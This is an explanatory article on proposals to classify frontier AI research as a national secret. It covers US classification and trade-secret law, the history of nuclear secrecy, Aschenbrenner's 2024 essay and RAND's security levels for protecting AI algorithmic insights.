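# Proposals to classify frontier AI research as a national secret

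## What it would mean to classify AI research

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to people who need to know it and who hold a security clearance, an official finding that they may receive it. The United States has restricted nuclear weapons research this way since 1946. Since 2024, a former OpenAI researcher, a commission that advises Congress on China, and others have proposed programmes or controls that would or might bring similar secrecy to frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. In 2026, the US government ran classified tests of AI models and asked laboratories to pause some research on code-breaking.

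The training recipe behind Muse Spark, a model Meta released in April 2026, is a clear example of the kind of discovery at issue, although nobody classified it. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the recipe reaches the same capabilities as the company's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing power. Meta's engineers tested the recipe on a series of small models, fitted a curve relating computing power to performance, and compared how much computation each approach needs to reach a given level of performance. They named the areas they had improved over nine months (the model's architecture, the optimization method and the selection of training data) but did not disclose the specific changes.

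Suppose a laboratory discovered a recipe that produced the same result at a tenth of the cost, and the government classified it. The laboratory could presumably keep using the recipe, but only with employees who had government clearance and on computers that met government security rules. It could not publish the recipe, and perhaps could not mention the saving either. A competitor would keep paying ten times as much until it discovered the recipe itself. An outside forecaster would see, at most, that the laboratory's models were improving faster than its spending could explain.

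### Levels, clearances and ownership

Most US classification rests on a presidential order rather than a statute. The current order is *Executive Order 13526* (2009), and the Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees the system. Officials classify information at one of three levels, based on the harm they would expect from its disclosure: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". Only the president, the vice president and officials with written authority may make the original decision to classify information, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage they expect. They must choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about which one applies, and leave the information unclassified if they have significant doubt about whether to classify it at all.

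A person may see classified information if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know the information. To assess eligibility, investigators look at criminal records, debts and foreign ties, and a Top Secret clearance often takes six to eighteen months. Someone with that clearance still can't read every Top Secret document, because need to know applies to each document separately. For exceptionally vulnerable information, a few senior officials can set up special access programmes, which admit a small number of people under stricter rules.

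The order's definition of need to know would fit an AI company badly. The executive branch must determine that a person requires the information to carry out or assist "a lawful and authorized governmental function". An engineer who wanted a classified training method to improve a commercial chatbot would not meet that test unless the government had first adopted the work as a governmental function.

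Ownership matters even more, because the order covers only information that the government owns, produces, has others produce for it, or controls. Meta's recipe appears to fall outside the order, since Meta's employees developed it for the company's own products. That would change if they had developed it under a government contract. A contractor who produces information that seems to require classification must protect it and promptly send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Restricted Data, the category for nuclear secrets, falls under a separate statute that covers more, and other laws give the government some control over private research.

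To be classified, information that passes the ownership test must also fall into one of eight categories. One of them, "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", is broad enough to cover most of frontier AI, and another includes cryptology. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment, nor may they classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. It is hard to say how far that last rule would prevent the classification of training methods, because a tenfold saving in computing power, for example, is a research result of general interest and plausibly also a military advantage.

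Under the order, the official who classifies information also sets a date or event for its release. If no earlier date or event is possible, the default is ten years, which the official may extend to 25. Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's leading language models, in 2017. If an official had classified it then, the default term would still be running, even if the design had leaked, because unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify information.

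### Company secrets and state secrets

AI companies already keep a lot of information secret. The U.S. Code (2021) defines a trade secret as business, scientific or technical information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect, and that has economic value because others do not generally know it. The definition covers intangible information as well as documents and code, so an unwritten training method can qualify.

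The U.S. Code's provisions on *Economic espionage* and related crimes punish the theft of trade secrets. A person who steals a trade secret for the economic benefit of anyone but the owner, knowing that this will injure the owner, faces up to ten years in prison. A thief who means to benefit a foreign government faces up to fifteen years and a $5 million fine, and an organization can be fined three times what the secret was worth to it. Neither an owner who gives the secret away nor a rival who reaches the same method through its own experiments commits a crime. An employee who reveals the secret in confidence to a government official, solely to report a suspected violation of law, is immune from liability under trade secret law.

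Disclosing a state secret can itself be an offence, even if nothing was stolen and no company was harmed. The United States has no general law against disclosing classified information, so prosecutors use narrower statutes. The U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, part of the Espionage Act of 1917, covers, among others, people who seek out defence information with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. *Disclosure of classified information* (2011) makes it a crime to publish classified information about codes and ciphers. Even without prosecution, government employees and contractors who leak, including through negligence, risk suspension, dismissal or loss of access to classified work.

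The larger difference is that a company can end its own secrecy whenever it likes. In July 2026 Anthropic chose to publish *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two attacks that its researchers had found using its model Claude Mythos Preview. The first significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The second works against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

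In December the company handled a more serious finding differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries, and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The statement does not describe the findings as classified, but the government had a say in their release that trade secret law does not give it. If an official had classified the findings, the companies would have lost the choice of whether to publish and would have had to wait for that official, a successor or another official with the authority to declassify them.

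### What the government could make secret

A proposal to classify AI research may concern any of five things.

- Algorithmic insights, or knowledge of how to train or run models better. Meta's recipe is an example. An insight may be short enough for a researcher to remember and take to the next job, so controlling it means controlling people as well as computers.

- Model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model without understanding how its developers built it. Meta used to let the public download the weights of its Llama models and, as *Life After Llama* recounts, dropped that strategy with Muse Spark.

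- Details of training runs, such as a model's size, the data that went into it and the computing power it took. Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's parameter count (the number of weights in the model) or its training data.

- Test results. In June 2026 President Trump, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A test can also turn up a discovery that officials want to hide for its own sake, as the cryptographic weaknesses show.

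- The existence of a model. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported for the news site Axios that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models after scrutiny that the public knew little about. He named none of them.

A government could keep some information about an AI model secret and leave the rest open. Meta, for example, kept the recipe and weights of Muse Spark private but published the model's test scores and mentioned that larger models were in development. Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that they don't reveal individually. An agency's own table of every laboratory's training runs might therefore be secret even if each entry were not.

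Researchers, journalists, forecasters and citizens without access to secret information judge the pace of AI progress from tests of released models, research papers, estimates of computing power, company statements and leaks. For example, Muse Spark's fourth place on an independent index of AI models comes from testing, the claim of a tenfold saving comes from a company, and VandeHei based his report on what he had picked up in Washington and San Francisco.

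### What the secrecy is for

Advocates of secrecy often conflate several purposes that call for different measures. One is to keep discoveries from rivals, especially foreign governments. VandeHei described a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal American laboratories' work on encryption and use it to break codes. On this view, American laboratories may use a discovery freely if it stays within the country or a circle of people with security clearances. The benefit lasts only until a rival makes the same discovery, and hiding the method may not delay that for long, because a competitor that learns a tenfold saving is possible knows the search is worth funding.

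Keeping a capability from malicious users is a separate aim that requires much less secrecy about research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly but limit the strongest of these capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI told the public about the danger and restricted use of the capability. Companies can impose such restrictions through customer checks and safeguards in the model, without classification.

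The most ambitious purpose is to stop people from making a discovery, or from using it once they have made it. Secrecy alone does not achieve this, since a classified project can still proceed at full speed. But the government can slow or stop the work by requiring clearances to do the research, not only to read the results. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for code-breaking and electronic intelligence, was considering such a rule in December 2026. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the draft rules would require clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work and give the agency a first look at any significant finding. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, though VandeHei thought it unclear whether every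 laboratory had complied. The government often requires clearances for private employees who do sensitive work for it, but Reuters noted that it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

These purposes can conflict. A pause at home may let a rival abroad take the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI raised a version of this objection in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Secrecy aimed at rivals can also hamper defence against malicious users, because people cannot repair a weakness they don't know about. In December the government and the companies settled on a partial disclosure. They withheld the methods but told the public enough about the weaknesses to urge a faster move to encryption without those weaknesses.

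## Nuclear research as the precedent for secret science

The companies that withheld their cryptography findings in December 2026 did so before any official had classified them. Nuclear physicists did much the same in 1940, when they began to withhold results on uranium fission while the US government showed little interest. Congress did not write nuclear secrecy into permanent law until 1946.

### The physicists' own censorship

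Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried about the problem since the early 1930s. He realized that if one neutron could set off a nuclear reaction that released two more neutrons, the reaction might sustain itself and release enormous energy. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes a study of Szilard by an institute concerned with AI risk, the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

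In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that neutrons could split uranium atoms. A chain reaction would be possible if each split, or fission, released enough new neutrons. Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep this research quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!", as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work.

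By mid-March the Columbia group had estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Szilard and his friends then proposed a pact. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, so that the journals could certify who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the effort.

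Frédéric Joliot, who led the French team, refused, and his refusal alone ended the pact. His group believed in open science, and they also feared losing credit and funding to anyone who published first. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented agreement, and they had learned of an American press report that wrongly suggested a laboratory in Washington had already announced their main result. In April 1939 *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

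Szilard tried again after war broke out in Europe. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper with detailed calculations for a reactor made of uranium and carbon, and asked the journal not to print it until further notice. Such a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was far easier to obtain than the main alternative, heavy water. That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and got a figure low enough to make a graphite reactor plausible. Szilard wanted to keep the figure secret. Fermi lost his temper at the suggestion, but he withheld the figure when George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually asked him to.

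### What the secrecy cost Germany

Weart thought that publishing this number might have changed the course of the war. In his account, German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, so they gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, but could never obtain enough of it. Historians and physicists have often repeated this story. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, also attributes the German decision to an error by the physicist Walther Bothe.

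*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) re-examines the German reports and reaches a different conclusion. Physicists express a material's tendency to absorb neutrons as an area, in millibarns, with smaller areas meaning less absorption. A German colleague of Bothe's had calculated that a carbon reactor could work only if this figure was at most 7.8. In January 1941 Bothe measured 9.2 for the purest graphite that German industry produced in quantity. He then burned some of it, measured the ash's absorption, and subtracted that to get 7.5 ± 1 for carbon itself.

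The true value for carbon is about 3.2, so Bothe was badly wrong about the element. Part of the error came from an inaccurate constant that Fermi also used. The rest came mainly from boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons very strongly. Much of the boron escaped when the graphite burned, so Bothe could not find it in the ash, and physicists did not understand how it escaped until the 1950s. His measurement was still largely right for the graphite he had. Recalculated with modern data, the value for the German graphite is 7.7, compared with 4.1 for the best graphite in the first American reactor. The Americans made theirs from an exceptionally pure petroleum coke they had found in Pennsylvania. Germany had no such coke and was short of ordinary coke for steel. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron but still judged that making purer carbon was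 practically impossible.

Fermi's 1940 figure was 3.0, which Park and colleagues think was close to the truth by luck. If he had published it, German physicists would have had good reason to suspect that their sample was impure. One of them, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months anyway. Neither result would have given Germany clean coke, so the secrecy around Fermi's measurement probably hurt Germany much less than Weart believed. Germany's own secrecy may also have done some harm. The army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly.

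### From voluntary to compulsory secrecy

In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that would also undergo fission. Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. Weeks later the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with fission, reported the first step of the same process. Scientists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

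The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up the system that Szilard had wanted. Journal editors sent possibly sensitive papers to a committee, Breit circulated them among its members, and he told the editors whether to print. He also answered one of the French objections of 1939 by saying that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates, so that the authors would keep their credit. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), the government's official account of the bomb project, Smyth judged the system very successful and stressed that it was "purely voluntary". Breit's promise had some effect after the war. An April 1946 letter to the editor of the *Physical Review*, described in APS News (2024), conveyed the army's wish to release research that scientists had withheld during the war.

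The Manhattan Project, the army's programme to build the bomb, replaced this voluntary system with compulsory secrecy from 1942. (A congressional commission borrowed its name for an AI proposal in 2024.) The army wanted secrecy to avoid spurring Germany to speed up its own work and to protect the project from covert operations. Employees needed clearances, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each of them to know only what the job required. They risked prosecution if they published their work, whereas scientists who had agreed to hold back papers in 1940 had remained free to publish them.

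Many of the project's scientists expected the controls to end with the war. Those who later founded the Federation of American Scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. They said Soviet physicists could discover the same facts about nature, so secrecy would delay them slightly at best and do serious harm. Fermi, who had reluctantly accepted secrecy, warned that the United States would lose its scientific lead unless research was free.

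Congress at first seemed to agree. Senator Brien McMahon's atomic energy bill of December 1945 was liberal towards research, and one section was titled "Dissemination of Information". In February 1946 the public learned that a Soviet defector had exposed a spy ring in Canada, and Groves told Congress that a British physicist had passed information about the bomb to Soviet agents. Legislators toughened the section and renamed it "Control of Information". The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed that August, gave control of the whole field to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission.

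### How information is born secret

The Act created the category of Restricted Data. As amended in 1954, the definition covers "all data" concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

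In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources to show how easily someone else could. The design plainly concerned one of the rule's three subjects, and the government had not already released it. On the government's reading, those two facts made the design Restricted Data from the moment Phillips produced it and made it illegal for anyone to circulate it in the United States, even though he had no clearance, government contract or secret documents.

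Information is ordinarily classified only when an official decides to classify it, but under the Atomic Energy Act, information on the listed subjects is secret until an official decides to release it, no matter who owns it. Lawyers call such information "born secret," a phrase that does not appear in the Act. The people who drafted the definition do not seem to have foreseen that the government would read "all data" so literally.

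The Commission, and later the Department of Energy, may remove information from the Restricted Data category after finding that its publication would not pose an undue risk to national security, but they may not add a new subject. McMahon presented this as a protection for the public, because the Commission could narrow the scope of the crime but never widen it. Someone who disclosed Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death until Congress removed that penalty in 1969.

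The rule made it hard for scientists to know what they could say. In the late 1940s some urged the Commission to publish detailed lists of what was *not* secret, so that researchers would not have to fear that every paper broke the law. In 1950 the Commission objected to an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. *Scientific American* changed the article and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed.

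The 1946 Act also prevented a private nuclear industry from growing. The government had a monopoly on reactors and their fuel, and companies that wanted to build power stations could see little of the science behind the reactors. The 1954 Act let the Commission license private reactors and give companies access to Restricted Data if their staff obtained clearances. It also let the Commission declassify entire categories of information at once. Power reactors could then become an ordinary but heavily regulated business, while weapons design stayed secret.

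The government later loosened the rule for research on separating isotopes, a step in making bomb material. Under notices from 1967 and 1972, scientists may work openly on a new separation method until it shows a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities, at which point the research becomes secret. This does not apply to gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge, the two methods already known to work.

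### The Progressive case

The government's one attempt to use the born secret rule against a magazine in court ended without a final ruling. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had a degree in economics and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he read public sources, toured weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission, and interviewed employees, usually telling them what he was working on. From this he worked out the central idea of the hydrogen bomb, which is that radiation from a fission explosion compresses and ignites a separate fusion stage.

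The editors sent the Department a draft for comment in March 1979. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data, and when the editors refused to withdraw it, the government went to court. It argued that it didn't matter that Morland had written the article, because the information was secret from birth. The magazine replied that everything in the article came from the public domain. A physicist at a government laboratory swore that any competent colleague could derive the same information from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors.

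Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, which barred publication while the case continued. US courts presume such prior restraints unconstitutional, but Warren feared that a mistaken ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war. Morland and his editors refused security clearances because the accompanying agreements would have stopped them from publishing. They therefore could not attend the closed hearings, and their own lawyers, who had accepted clearances, could not tell them what had happened there.

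The government's position weakened over the following months. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with details of hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Warren held that officials had declassified the report by mistake and that this did not make it public. Scientists at another laboratory complained that the government's sworn statements had confirmed that Morland's design was broadly correct, which nobody could have known from public sources. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter to a senator describing what he had worked out and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September 1979.

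The government dropped the case as moot because silencing *The Progressive* could no longer protect the information. The magazine ran Morland's article in November, and no higher court ever decided whether Congress may make a private citizen's ideas secret from birth. Officials who want to suppress research in any field face the same practical difficulty, because persuading a judge that the research is dangerous usually requires showing that it is correct.

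### How outsiders judged hidden progress

Foreign scientists and intelligence agencies tried to follow secret nuclear programmes from the outside, with mixed success. The best-known inference came from Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant. According to the Linda Hall Library's short biography of him, he searched the journals for work on fission in 1942 and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on it for two years. He concluded that scientists there must be working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin. *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, an encyclopedia entry, adds that he wrote to leading scientists and officials in 1941 and 1942.

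By 1942 Flerov was right, but he could infer from the missing papers only that physicists had something to hide, not how far the work had gone. Breit's committee had begun withholding American papers in mid-1940. According to Smyth, the US government had approved only sixteen uranium projects by November 1941, worth about $300,000 in total, and did not decide to expand the effort until that December. A reader who noticed the gap in early 1941 and inferred a large American bomb programme would have been wrong. Flerov's letter also achieved less than popular accounts tend to suggest. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute that publishes translated Soviet documents, Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943 both because his scientists urged him to and because of intelligence reports about the Allied project.

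The Soviet Union soon had a much better source in the Smyth Report, which went on sale on 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Groves, his scientific adviser Richard Tolman and Smyth had agreed that a fact could appear if readers needed it to understand the project, if it was already known or easy to deduce, or if it did not matter for making bombs. The report explained the project's science and organization in general terms. It also disclosed that the Columbia measurements of 1940 had made carbon look promising as a moderator, which Szilard had fought to keep secret. A reader who knew the criteria could also assume that a missing technical step was probably both important and hard to guess.

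American intelligence had no comparable account of the Soviet programme, and it misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb. In July 1948 the CIA told the president, in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that a bomb was remotely possible by mid-1950 but most likely in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September CIA analysts circulated a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. President Truman announced the test three days later (Burr 2009).

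The analysts first hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers. Soviet secrecy soon made that impossible, so they turned to physical resources, above all uranium (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). They believed the Soviet Union had little usable ore, and they used the American project to estimate how long each stage would take. In doing so, they made too little allowance for espionage, for the information the United States had published after the war, and for the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work.

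The analysts also had evidence of large-scale Soviet uranium production. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of purified calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced between 3 and 5 tons of calcium a *year*. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts trusted their ore estimates instead and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly.

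Radioactive debris finally revealed the test. An American weather plane had caught the debris on its filters on 3 September during a flight from Japan to Alaska. The analysts could then work backwards from the test. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949), a revised memorandum of 25 October, concluded that the Soviet Union must have been running a plutonium-producing reactor since about October 1948.

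### How well the analogy fits AI

Congress could define nuclear secrets by subject because nuclear weapons depend on specific physical materials. Nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and few people outside governments have any use for either in the quantities a bomb requires. An AI training method, by contrast, is an idea that someone can write as software. Universities teach the basic methods, companies sell products built on them, and many of the important papers have been public for years. If Congress copied the 1946 definition to cover "all data" concerning the training of AI models, it would classify lecture notes and code that many people already have.

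The commercial difference is just as large. In 1946 there was no nuclear power industry to disrupt, and Congress still had to rewrite the law eight years later to let one develop. A similar AI law would immediately affect companies with products on the market and engineers who move between them. The government could issue clearances and licences, as it did for reactor companies after 1954, but it would be doing so for an industry already in operation.

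Model weights are a closer match for plutonium. Only their developer has them at first, outsiders cannot easily recreate them, and a company can lock them up. But unlike plutonium, weights can be copied, so a thief can steal them without removing the original.

A narrower AI law might follow the rule on isotope separation by leaving research open until it shows a reasonable potential for some dangerous capability. Deciding when that happens would be hard, because a laboratory that tests its recipes on small models, as Meta did, could find a valuable method well before it had built anything dangerous. Officials would then have to decide from a graph of the test results whether to make the method secret.

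Defenders of the nuclear analogy can reply that frontier AI also depends on physical resources. Training the most capable models takes vast numbers of specialized chips and the electricity to run them, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. A government can count chips, restrict their export and see large data centres from the air. A student who understands a training method still cannot build a frontier model, just as Phillips could not build the bomb he designed.

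The nuclear record suggests some caution about relying on control of scarce inputs to contain a rival's programme. After the war the United States and Britain bought up high-grade uranium ore abroad, and Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing it. Their analysts concluded that these measures had contained the Soviet programme, but by 1946 the Soviet Union was already mining poorer ore in the Urals.

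Keeping methods secret may add little if a rival cannot get enough chips, because it may be unable to use a method even if it learns it. German physicists, similarly, could not have used Fermi's number to build a good reactor without purer graphite. But some AI discoveries reduce the need for chips. A method that cuts the required computing power by nine-tenths is most useful to a rival that is short of chips, so the harder a government makes it to buy chips, the more reason it has to guard such methods. The government would also have to assume that the shortage gives the rival a strong reason to look for them.

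## Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 case for locking down AI laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, self-published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that the United States was restricting chip exports but failing to protect its AI research methods. Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated that export controls might triple the cost of computing power for Chinese laboratories, but that American laboratories were leaking improvements worth just as much. He concluded that the laboratories needed the kind of security that protects weapons programmes, and that the government would eventually take charge of the work. He now runs a hedge fund that invests in AI.

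### Why a few months might matter

Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. His argument required only that a model could do the job of an AI researcher.

He got the date by extrapolation. He measured progress in "effective compute", which multiplies the computing power used to train a model by the efficiency of the training methods, so a method that needs a tenth of the computing power counts as much as ten times the chips. He estimated that computing power and efficiency had each grown roughly threefold a year. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expected another three to six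 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with five as his best guess. He also expected developers to give models tools, memory and time to think, which would turn chatbots into something like remote workers.

A company with an automated AI researcher could run millions of copies of it. Aschenbrenner thought the copies might make a decade of progress in a year and soon produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. He admitted that his estimates were very uncertain. Laboratories were running out of internet text to train on, and progress could stall if they found no way past this "data wall".

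He also believed that superintelligence would decide wars. He thought a country with a lead of about two years could disable a rival's military by hacking, send swarms of tiny drones to find and sabotage its nuclear forces, and build enough interceptors to stop its missiles. If AI was improving fast enough, a lead of a few months might suffice. Much of the case for secrecy rests on this premise, because secrecy usually only delays a rival, and a short delay matters little unless a small lead is very valuable.

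### What the secrets are worth

Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead of Chinese ones if they could keep their algorithmic insights secret. He estimated that this lead would be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times a rival's computing power. That range is consistent with his estimate that methods become about three times as efficient each year, since efficiency would then grow about tenfold in two years and a hundredfold in four.

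Aschenbrenner thought the next few research insights might be unusually important. Laboratories were trying to overcome a shortage of training data by using text written by models and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results. He argued that China would be stuck without these inventions, however many chips it had. He predicted that American laboratories would make the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months and soon leak them.

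His growth rate has held up as a rough figure and may have been too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho reviewed the available estimates and found error bars running from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess was about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which studies the cost of running models, not training them, puts the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year.

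It is less clear that these gains come from secrets of the kind Aschenbrenner described. Ho suspects that much of the improvement comes from better training data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions. A spy could copy this data, but nobody could pass it on in conversation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new methods in experiments on small models. At 2023 levels of computing power, the switch from an older network design to the transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both ideas were public by 2022.

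The same experiments cast some doubt on the claim that a rival short of chips has the most to gain from a stolen method. The transformer's advantage over the older design grew with scale, from about 6 times at 10<sup>15</sup> computing operations to 26 times at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A laboratory with few chips would gain less from such a method than one with many. However, the experiments stop at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and the figures for frontier models are extrapolated by another five orders of magnitude.

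The forecast about leaks came partly true, though perhaps not through espionage. Reinforcement learning did become the next big advance, in OpenAI's o1, and the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months while using less computing power. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had relied on distillation, training one model to imitate the outputs of another. A company can do that as a customer, without spying.

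### Why insights are hard to guard

In *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of his essay, Aschenbrenner described laboratories with almost no defences. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks. He also wrote that they talked at parties in San Francisco and worked behind windows that anyone could look through, and that a Chinese company could offer any of them $100 million to change jobs. His sources included public information, general knowledge of the field and, by his own account, gossip, which makes much of this hard to check.

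Aschenbrenner had stronger evidence about Google, which he thought probably had the best security of any AI company. US prosecutors had charged a Google engineer with stealing AI code. According to the indictment, he pasted source files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had also admitted it was at level 0 on its own security scale. Aschenbrenner thought a laboratory would need level 3 to defend against North Korea, and that level 4 would offer some chance against the most capable states.

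Aschenbrenner wanted to protect both model weights and insights, but he thought protecting insights was more urgent. A stolen insight improves every model the thief trains from then on, whereas stealing GPT-4's weights would have given the thief only one model that was soon out of date.

Insights are also much smaller than model weights. The weights of a frontier model can fill terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few guarded servers and limit how quickly data leaves. An insight can fit in a sentence, such as the rule that model size and training data should increase in equal proportion as computing power grows. Aschenbrenner credited that rule with at least a threefold saving in computing power at the scale of GPT-3.

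Some people doubt that a thief could do much with a sentence like that, because large training runs depend on practical skill that nobody writes down. Aschenbrenner replied that Chinese laboratories already had the skill, since they were training large models. He thought they lacked the recipe, which an insider could explain in an hour-long call. DeepSeek's later success suggests he was right that Chinese laboratories had the skill.

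Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied the problem for RAND, an American research organization, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They identified 44 ways an adversary could get at insights, which exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. The experts they consulted thought that attackers at every level of skill could easily exploit people and sloppy procedures. Some of the largest risks require no skill from an attacker, such as an employee saying too much in a conference talk.

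### RAND's five levels

The RAND researchers describe five levels of protection for insights, each matched to a more capable attacker than the last. The levels concern only what an organization does, so a company could in principle adopt even the strictest one while its insights legally remained ordinary trade secrets.

Levels 1 and 2 are good industry practice, and many frontier developers may already meet them. At level 3, a company formally sorts its information by sensitivity, watches for disloyal insiders, divides its networks and checks its suppliers. These measures should give real protection against insiders and organized criminals, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could adopt them and still operate like a company.

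At levels 4 and 5, researchers would work in isolated facilities with shielding against stray electromagnetic signals, undergo vetting to government standards, and accept limits on their travel and communications. A company might need the government's help with some of this.

From level 2 up, the main tool is compartments, which limit each person to the information their work requires. This reduces the number of devices that hold an insight and the number of people who know all of it. The researchers doubt that a company could pick out a few of its most valuable secrets and guard only those, because so many valuable insights are easy to pass on.

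Each organization can choose its own security level. A company that thought spies were mainly after its weights, for example, might reasonably hold the weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. In 2024, Aschenbrenner would have considered that a mistake.

### From company security to a government project

Aschenbrenner proposed tightening security in stages. He thought AI companies could protect themselves against ordinary industrial espionage by copying secretive trading firms. People at such firms had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their advantage, yet the firms kept their secrets.

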